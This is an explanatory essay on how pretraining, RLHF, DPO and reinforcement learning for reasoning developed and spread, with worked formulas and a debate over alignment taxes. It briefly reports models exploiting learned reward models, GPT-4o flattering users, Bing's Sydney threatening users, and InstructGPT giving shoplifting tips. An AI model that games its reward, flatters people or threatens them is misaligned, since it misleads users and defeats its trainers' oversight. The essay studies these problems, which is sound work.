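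Hardly anyone was making money from large language models in 2020, and ChatGPT was more than two years away. DeepMind and Google acted on test scores and a forecast that the scores would keep rising, instead of profit. A persuader can produce that kind of evidence. The scaling-law paper was an argument about how companies should spend their money, and it persuaded them because any company with enough processors could check it on small models first.

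Developers became cautious about releasing models again once caution also served their commercial interests. OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters and sold access through a programming interface, and AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur soon did the same. This kept the model out of the hands of both spammers and competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google kept its language models private, and that her managers were sincerely worried. Money therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the practice lasted where safety and commercial interest both favored it.

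### The paradigm in 2026

Pretraining by next-word prediction remains the first stage in building most leading models. Developers then train the models further with human feedback and with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hardware costs once limited who could use the method, but they have fallen sharply for small models. By 2024, Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

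The architecture has changed more than the training objective. In a standard transformer, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, instead carry forward a summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to length. Because the summary can lose details that attention could retrieve, several developers have built hybrids that combine a few attention layers with many more efficient ones. AI21 Labs released a hybrid called Jamba, and NVIDIA, IBM and Alibaba have released others. A few models, such as Falcon Mamba from Abu Dhabi, use no attention at all.

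Developers have also chosen architectures based on cost and test results. In early 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax built a large model around a form of attention that needs less computation, but it returned to full attention for its next generation because the other form did worse on complicated reasoning. The leading American developers no longer publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the best models still follow the 2017 transformer design.

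Some experiments also change the training objective. Diffusion language models (unrelated to Cottier's use of "diffusion") start from masked or scrambled text and refine many tokens at once. Google and the start-up Inception have shown fast versions. These models are still self-supervised, because they learn by reconstructing existing text.

A few prominent researchers think this approach will not lead to human-level intelligence. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that a language model learns to imitate what people write and gets no feedback on whether its own actions had the results it predicted. Reinforcement learning for reasoning partly answers this objection by rewarding models for solving problems, but only after pretraining on human text.

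François Chollet built a test in 2019 to expose what he saw as the weakness of such systems. Solvers of his ARC puzzles must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, and memorised text is of little help. In June 2024 Clark reported that the best score was 34%, against the 85% or so that the test's creators guessed people would get. He took the gap as a sign that generative models might need new ideas. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 97.5% on the original version of the test for Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). The result undercuts any claim that systems built on pretraining cannot solve such puzzles. But these models also go through reinforcement learning, so it does not show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

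The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child or an animal learns by watching the world, and that systems producing one token at a time cannot plan reliably. He objects to next-word prediction but supports self-supervised learning, which he has promoted for longer than most researchers. He wants systems that learn from video and predict an abstract description of what happens next rather than every detail.

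LeCun held these views while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The research laboratory he had founded there built both OPT-175B and LLaMA, and Meta then spent billions of dollars on their successors. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company that would pursue his own approach.

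## How training on human feedback spread

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what the person typing wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more writing assignments instead of a story. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this by training the model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. People worried about the long-term safety of AI did much of the early work on RLHF. By early 2024 most large developers used it or a similar method, though safety was rarely their only reason.

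### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well an egg has been scrambled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to learn the reward from people instead. Its six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They linked the difficulty of writing rewards to a worry in AI safety that a system might maximise a badly written reward without doing what its designers wanted.

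In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", human raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. The raters judged less than 1% of the system's behavior. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and scored the rest.

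With a language model, the developer samples several answers to the same prompt and asks a rater which is best. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which resembles the one behind chess ratings, turns two scores into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 73%. At two points it is 88%. The loss for one comparison is

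$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $w$ is the answer the rater chose and $l$ is the one they rejected. A reward model that puts the two a point apart in the right order has a loss of 0.31, and in the wrong order 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Trouble starts when the language model finds answers that score well only because the reward model has never seen anything like them. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about a model that OpenAI trained too hard to write positive text. It ended up answering every prompt with a description of a wedding party. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

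$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the model it started from. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value OpenAI later used, an answer that has become a thousand times as likely loses 0.14 points.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that for much of training, the reward rose with the square root of the model's drift from its starting point, so doubling the gain took four times the drift. They also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one reward model while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the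 score from the reward model used in training rose above the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting that reward model's quirks.

### From Reddit summaries to InstructGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. Christiano expected simple versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fail eventually, because people cannot judge work they don't understand. He wanted to use it as a base for methods in which AI systems help the human judges.

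A first attempt to train language models on human feedback, in mid-2017, did not look worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. The project's raters liked summaries that mostly copied sentences from the original text, and they often disagreed with the researchers about quality.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and supervised their raters more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their results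 by about five percentage points.

OpenAI next tried the method on the requests that customers typed into its test page for GPT-3. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons and is much quicker than judging 36 pairs separately. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings, then used PPO to train GPT-3 further to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

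Raters preferred the answers of the smallest resulting InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

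The safety results were weaker. InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it was no less biased. When the prompt asked for offensive text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. It also gave shoplifting tips to someone who asked. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in training and left the handling of harmful requests for later work, so InstructGPT mainly did what its users asked.

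### What InstructGPT cost

OpenAI counted computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640. For the largest InstructGPT, imitation took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60:

$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3{,}640} \approx 1.8\%.$$

This leaves out failed experiments, raters and salaries, which is why Leike's 5–20% for the whole project is so much higher.

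The model also got worse at some standard tests. OpenAI reduced the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept practising next-word prediction while it learned to please the raters. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
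| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With examples in the prompt, the mixture recovered most of the performance lost to RLHF, but scores on DROP hardly recovered without examples. In tests on the smallest model, raising the drift penalty to a hundred times its normal value did not work as a substitute for the mixture.

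The remedy probably used most of the computation. OpenAI mixed in eight pieces of pretraining text for each of 256,000 practice answers. If each piece was about 2,000 tokens long, the most the model could take in at once, this used around 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. This extra computation was a development tax, which OpenAI accepted to avoid most of a performance tax.

Few customers would have noticed the remaining losses on standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues found that 57% of prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% asked for the kinds of classification and question answering that those tests measure.

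### Who adopted it, and when

RLHF first reached other developers through people who had worked on it at OpenAI, so DeepMind and Anthropic did not need outsiders to persuade them. Irving, by then at DeepMind, co-wrote the papers on both of its early language models trained this way: GopherCite, which backs up its answers with quotations, and the chatbot Sparrow. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, helped start Anthropic and are both named on its first RLHF paper.

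| Developer | Early language model trained with RLHF | Published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Versions of GPT-2 for summaries and stories | September 2019 |
| DeepMind | GopherCite | March 2022 |
| Anthropic | An experimental assistant | April 2022 |
| Google | Bard | 2023 |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | September 2023 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM (a simplified variant) | January 2024 |

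Everyone below Anthropic in the table came after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google had published its LaMDA chatbot in January 2022, but Bai and colleagues note that it learned from people's ratings through supervised methods, not reinforcement learning. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* (2023), a survey of the weaknesses of RLHF, called RLHF a key component of GPT-4, Claude and Bard. That October, Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) reported that the Canadian developer Cohere, once sceptical of RLHF, was trying hard to hire engineers to build it.

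Meta reported that many of the Llama 2 researchers had at first preferred to train on written examples and considered reinforcement learning unstable and rather obscure. They changed their minds during the project because reinforcement learning worked well and took less money and time. They collected more than a million comparisons of their own and added the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. Anthropic had released its data partly in the hope that others would use it to build safer models, so in this case a deliberate attempt to spread a safety practice reached a competitor.

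### Cheaper feedback and different rules

Human comparisons cost money, and raters who look for harmful answers have to read them. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human feedback for helpfulness but used a model to judge harm. The model being trained first criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to a list of written principles, the constitution, and is trained on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the same principles, and its choices replace human judgments about harm in training the reward model. OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-4, using a model with written instructions to check whether refusals were appropriate.

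Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2023, removes the reward model altogether. It relies on a known result about reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, which is that the best possible model satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

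$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves a loss the developer can compute from the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

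The model doesn't have to write any answers during training, which saves a lot of computation and removes much of what can go wrong. DeepSeek used the method for its first general chatbot and found that it improved open-ended answers while hardly changing scores on standard tests. Meta switched to it for Llama 3 in 2024, reporting that it took less computation than PPO on large models and worked better. But the model learns only from the answers in the dataset, so a developer who wants it to learn from its newest mistakes has to collect new comparisons.

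The method does not specify what to reward, and developers have made different choices. DeepMind gave Sparrow's raters specific rules to check, such as whether the chatbot had pretended to be human. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer has reason to penalise answers that an American one might reward. The method, which safety researchers had proposed, can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

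By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning on a large scale to reward answers that a program can check, as well as for preference training. Preference training still covered what no program can check, such as tone, usefulness and when to refuse. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes a final stage that combines both kinds of reward, and Alibaba described a similar stage for Qwen3 that May. Anthropic listed human feedback and Constitutional AI among the methods it used for Claude Opus 4. Leading American developers don't publish how much they use each method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work human raters still do.

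Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, think the field does this training at the wrong stage. They call it "lipstick on a pig", because a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining and users can still fairly easily talk it out of the behavior added later. They propose rewriting the pretraining data so that it teaches values from the start. Unlike RLHF, this would require changing the training paradigm.

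### Was the tax negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* cites RLHF as an early example of a safety method that makes models more capable. On this view, developers adopted it because they would have fallen behind without it, and few did so out of concern about catastrophe. The essay suggests that researchers look for more such methods, since methods that companies want for selfish reasons can spread without agreement or enforcement.

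Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's small models did much worse on standard tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. This suggests that the training mostly helped the models interpret questions and added little knowledge. The same training also made models already specialised in code better at programming.

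The result doesn't hold everywhere. OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's, but its test scores still fell until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the training. Even scores on HellaSwag, a test both companies used, fell without the mixture. However, standard tests miss much of the benefit of this training. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that pretrained models are so awkward to use that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of similar size.

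A commenter on the negative-tax essay objected that in RLHF, raters reward both answers that help the user and answers that avoid harm. If a developer told raters to ignore harm, the model would probably be more useful to many customers, since refusals are a common complaint. The essay's defenders replied that GPT-4 differs from its pretrained version in much more than its refusals.

Anthropic's data mostly supports the objection. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so the two often conflict. Larger models did better when trained on both, so the conflict may shrink, but it hasn't gone away. InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, and customers still liked it. Only the part of RLHF that trains a model to do what people ask has a clearly negative alignment tax.

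Some kinds of harmlessness are also commercially useful, since companies don't want a chatbot that insults their customers. Refusing to help the rare user with a dangerous project is a weakest-link practice, and it brings much less commercial reward.

Another commenter distinguished how safety work affects usefulness on average from how much harder it is to build a safe advanced AI than a dangerous one. RLHF could make today's products better and still leave the dangerous system easier to build. The essay's defenders accepted this distinction.

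### Did RLHF speed up AI?

If RLHF made products better, it may also have drawn money into the race that safety researchers feared. Christiano responded to this criticism in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers need to build a simple solution before they can study how it fails, and that few people will work on the failures of a method nobody uses. He thought imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF for products, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He later made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

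Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also didn't believe that others would soon have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built RLHF except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap was two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He overlooked DeepMind, but Irving, who had also come from OpenAI, worked on its models.

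Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than the original GPT-3. He cited comparisons he had seen of two models that OpenAI had sold to developers. They showed a real but modest improvement from text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating highly rated answers, to text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF. This is the closest thing to a controlled test in the dispute, though the two models may have differed in other ways.

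Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka estimated that the world invested $200–500 billion a year in AI, broadly defined, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had raised this by 2–5%. Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought more of the new money would go directly into building advanced AI and that Google and Microsoft were now racing. RLHF would account for only part of either delay.

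In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, began to threaten and insult users. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. A third suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers. If so, RLHF's safety and commercial benefits were largely the same.

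Christiano's claim that others would have built RLHF anyway also reduces the credit he can take for it. One critic said that, if the claim was true, the work was neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters because researchers can start the next steps earlier. But he conceded that the next steps had mostly not worked on GPT-3. He had expected methods in which AI systems debate a hard question or divide it up to show promise on fairly small models, and he underestimated the size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. Another argument was that safety researchers could have let others build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Christiano found this more compelling than the charge that he had sped up AI.

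## How reinforcement learning for reasoning was copied within months

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and hid most of the model's written reasoning. Six rivals still released similar models within six months.

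Researchers call such a system a reasoning model, and the text it writes before its answer a chain of thought. They had known since 2022 that a language model solves more problems if the prompt tells it to think step by step. Training made the new models much better at thinking this way.

### Rewarding whatever leads to the right answer

OpenAI did not publish its method, so the best public description comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer. The model writes a chain of thought and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes all the text of the successful attempts more likely, including the chain of thought, so nobody has to write out the right steps or judge the steps the model wrote.

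This kind of reinforcement learning works only where a program can check the result. DeepSeek used mathematics problems, programming tasks with test cases, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For these tasks it also avoided learned reward models like those used in RLHF, because it had found that a language model learns to exploit them in long training runs. When it used one to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

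DeepSeek's way of turning rewards into training is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Suppose a problem asks how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24. The model makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, and four of them end with 24. The rewards are four ones and twelve zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each attempt then gets a score known as its advantage:

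$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A right answer scores $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and a wrong one scores $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Training makes the four right attempts more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

Every word in an attempt gets the same score as the whole attempt. Suppose all four correct attempts began by factoring 360 correctly, as did two wrong attempts that made mistakes later. The factoring step is then reinforced four times and discouraged twice, for a total of roughly $4 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 = 5.8$, so the model learns to factor even though no one told it that this step was good. Bad steps are also reinforced when the attempt ends in a right answer. That must happen fairly often with multiple-choice questions, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The method relies on good steps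 appearing in correct attempts more often than bad steps do.

The scores depend on how hard the model finds the problem:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, has no effect on training. The developer therefore needs many problems that the model solves some of the time, and a base model good enough to find the right answer by chance. A single lucky success can get a lot of weight, as the 3.87 in the table shows. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a later variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, which would reduce that score to 0.94.

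The training step itself maximises the average over the attempts of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model writes attempt $i$, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ so that one batch of attempts cannot change the model too much. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, a right answer adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 1.2 times as likely. DeepSeek found that a tight limit made the model worse and set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first round of training for R1, which raises the upper limit to eleven. The last term is a drift penalty like the one in RLHF. DeepSeek kept it small and measured drift from a recent copy of the model, so over thousands of steps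 the model could move far from where it began.

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is very hard when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the other attempts. It was mainly a convenience, since carefully tuned PPO came close to it in DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model.

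### Ten weeks alone

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 problems, o1-preview 45%, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, 74%. Two graphs showed accuracy rising smoothly, one as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning and the other as it let the model think for longer.

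OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not disclose the algorithm, training data or model size. Users saw a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the raw text for signs of trouble, and had also weighed user experience and "competitive advantage".

These are the first reasoning models that its main rivals announced:

| Developer | Model | Announced | Days after o1-preview |
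|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The Chinese start-up Moonshot had already announced a mathematics-only model in mid-November, which puts it slightly ahead of DeepSeek if that model counts.

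For GPT-3, a better model took 19 months to appear, and an equivalent that outsiders could get took 23 months. The comparison slightly favors the newer models, because Cottier counted only models about as good as GPT-3. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, a report on the release, it did worse on graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. One early user found it as good as o1-preview at contest mathematics but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

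The full DeepSeek-R1 fits Cottier's standard better. It came out on 20 January 2025 with results close to those of the full o1, and anyone could download it. That was 130 days after OpenAI announced o1's scores and 46 days after it put the finished o1 on sale. Even the longer of these lags was less than a fifth of GPT-3's 23 months.

All these lags measure the time between announcements. A company that announced a model in November may have begun work on it long before September, so the lags show how long OpenAI had the market to itself, not how long copying took.

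### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for any one token. It first trained this model into R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with no human examples of good reasoning. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

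R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek took the most common answer out of 16 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%. The chains of thought grew longer without any reward for length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens.

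R1-Zero may have seen the test problems during training. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with its test questions, but it concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases. V3-Base's training data also included text from as late as July 2024, months after that year's AIME. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after July 2024 is more convincing.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought and followed instructions poorly, so DeepSeek built R1 in several rounds. It first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable chains of thought, which human annotators and a model had rewritten in a conversational style, and then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other ordinary tasks, and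 trained V3-Base again on both sets. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for the final 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training.

The readable examples initially cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, but the later rounds restored it. The table compares the finished model with R1-Zero, o1, and DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot V3, which has the same base. The o1 figures are OpenAI's own because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

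| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider, practical coding (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 at contest mathematics, came close at contest programming and was well behind on obscure facts. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

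DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at only $294,000, based on 147,000 processor-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the base model, whose final training run DeepSeek had put at about $5.6 million. The two main training phases took 278 hours, less than twelve days, on 512 processors. Every developer in the list of rivals already had a base model, so for them reinforcement learning on checkable answers was an additional step in post-training. That is probably the main reason it spread so much faster than GPT-3, which other companies could match only by training a giant model from scratch.

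### Small models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, a procedure known as distillation. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two of Meta's Llama. They learned to imitate R1's chains of thought and answers, without going through reinforcement learning themselves.

In DeepSeek's first published results, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. That May, DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the output of an improved R1. The new model scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME, about the same as o3-mini, one of OpenAI's newer reasoning models, at its medium setting. Contest mathematics is the most favourable test for such models, and the small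 model did less well on science and coding. Still, anyone with a good model's chains of thought can evidently skip the most difficult part of the work.

By hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI closed off the cheapest way to copy the model, so rivals had to do the reinforcement learning themselves. DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview showed its whole chain of thought from the first day, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted. Two months later DeepSeek released R1's parameters under a licence that let others train on its output, and from then on hiding o1's reasoning gave OpenAI very little protection.

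### Why it spread so quickly

Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, that more of it worked better, and roughly how large the gain was. Research directors who had hesitated to commit processors to the idea now had little reason to hold back. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described Alibaba's QwQ as "clearly inspired by" o1. Alibaba released the QwQ model without a research paper, so its rivals could not learn the method from Alibaba either.

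Groups needed more than the graph to train such a model, but some were well prepared. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google had published STaR, a method that has a model write out its reasoning and then trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer. DeepSeek introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview, and used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters that beat open models up to ten times its size on mathematics. To get from there to R1-Zero, DeepSeek had to replace the learned reward model with a program that checked answers, allow much longer responses and start from a far better base model.

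It is hard to say how much of this DeepSeek would have done without o1. Ten weeks would have been long enough to react, since the eventual training took less than two weeks, but the timing would also fit if DeepSeek had already been close to finishing. Probably both played a part, and groups that already had the right components learned in September which ones to combine.

Ideas may also have travelled with people, as they did with RLHF, but there is less evidence of it this time. Three of o1's developers discussed the model in a public talk that OpenAI posted in October, but only in general terms. If anything, the best-known move is evidence against this explanation. John Schulman, who had helped lead post-training at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024, yet Anthropic was the last of the six to release a reasoning model. Anthropic may have waited until it could combine quick answers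 and long reasoning in one model.

OpenAI offered another explanation in January 2025, when it told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. DeepSeek says it did not do this deliberately when training V3-Base, but that some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Such text could have improved the base model, but it could hardly have taught R1-Zero to reason at length, because OpenAI never showed o1's full chain of thought.

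R1's paper and parameters cannot explain the early adopters, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had all released reasoning models before January 2025, and Moonshot published on the same day as R1. The paper also came too late to have mattered much for Grok 3, released four weeks afterward, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five weeks afterward. Its influence was on everyone else. In March, Alibaba claimed that a new 32-billion-parameter QwQ performed about as well as R1. University groups that could never have trained a model like V3-Base adopted GRPO and began to modify it. *AgentMath* (2025), published in December, still used GRPO as its core algorithm, though without the drift penalty. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provided a peer-reviewed description of the method in *Nature*, which no one outside OpenAI has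 for o1.

### A costly method that needed no advocate

Reasoning models are expensive to run. R1-Lite-Preview solved 21% of AIME problems using fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% using more than 100,000, over a hundred times as much text. Developers accepted a cost hundreds of times as high as the 10% that had worried Leike, because customers could see the benefit. This suggests that the size of a safety tax matters less than whether buyers notice a benefit from it.

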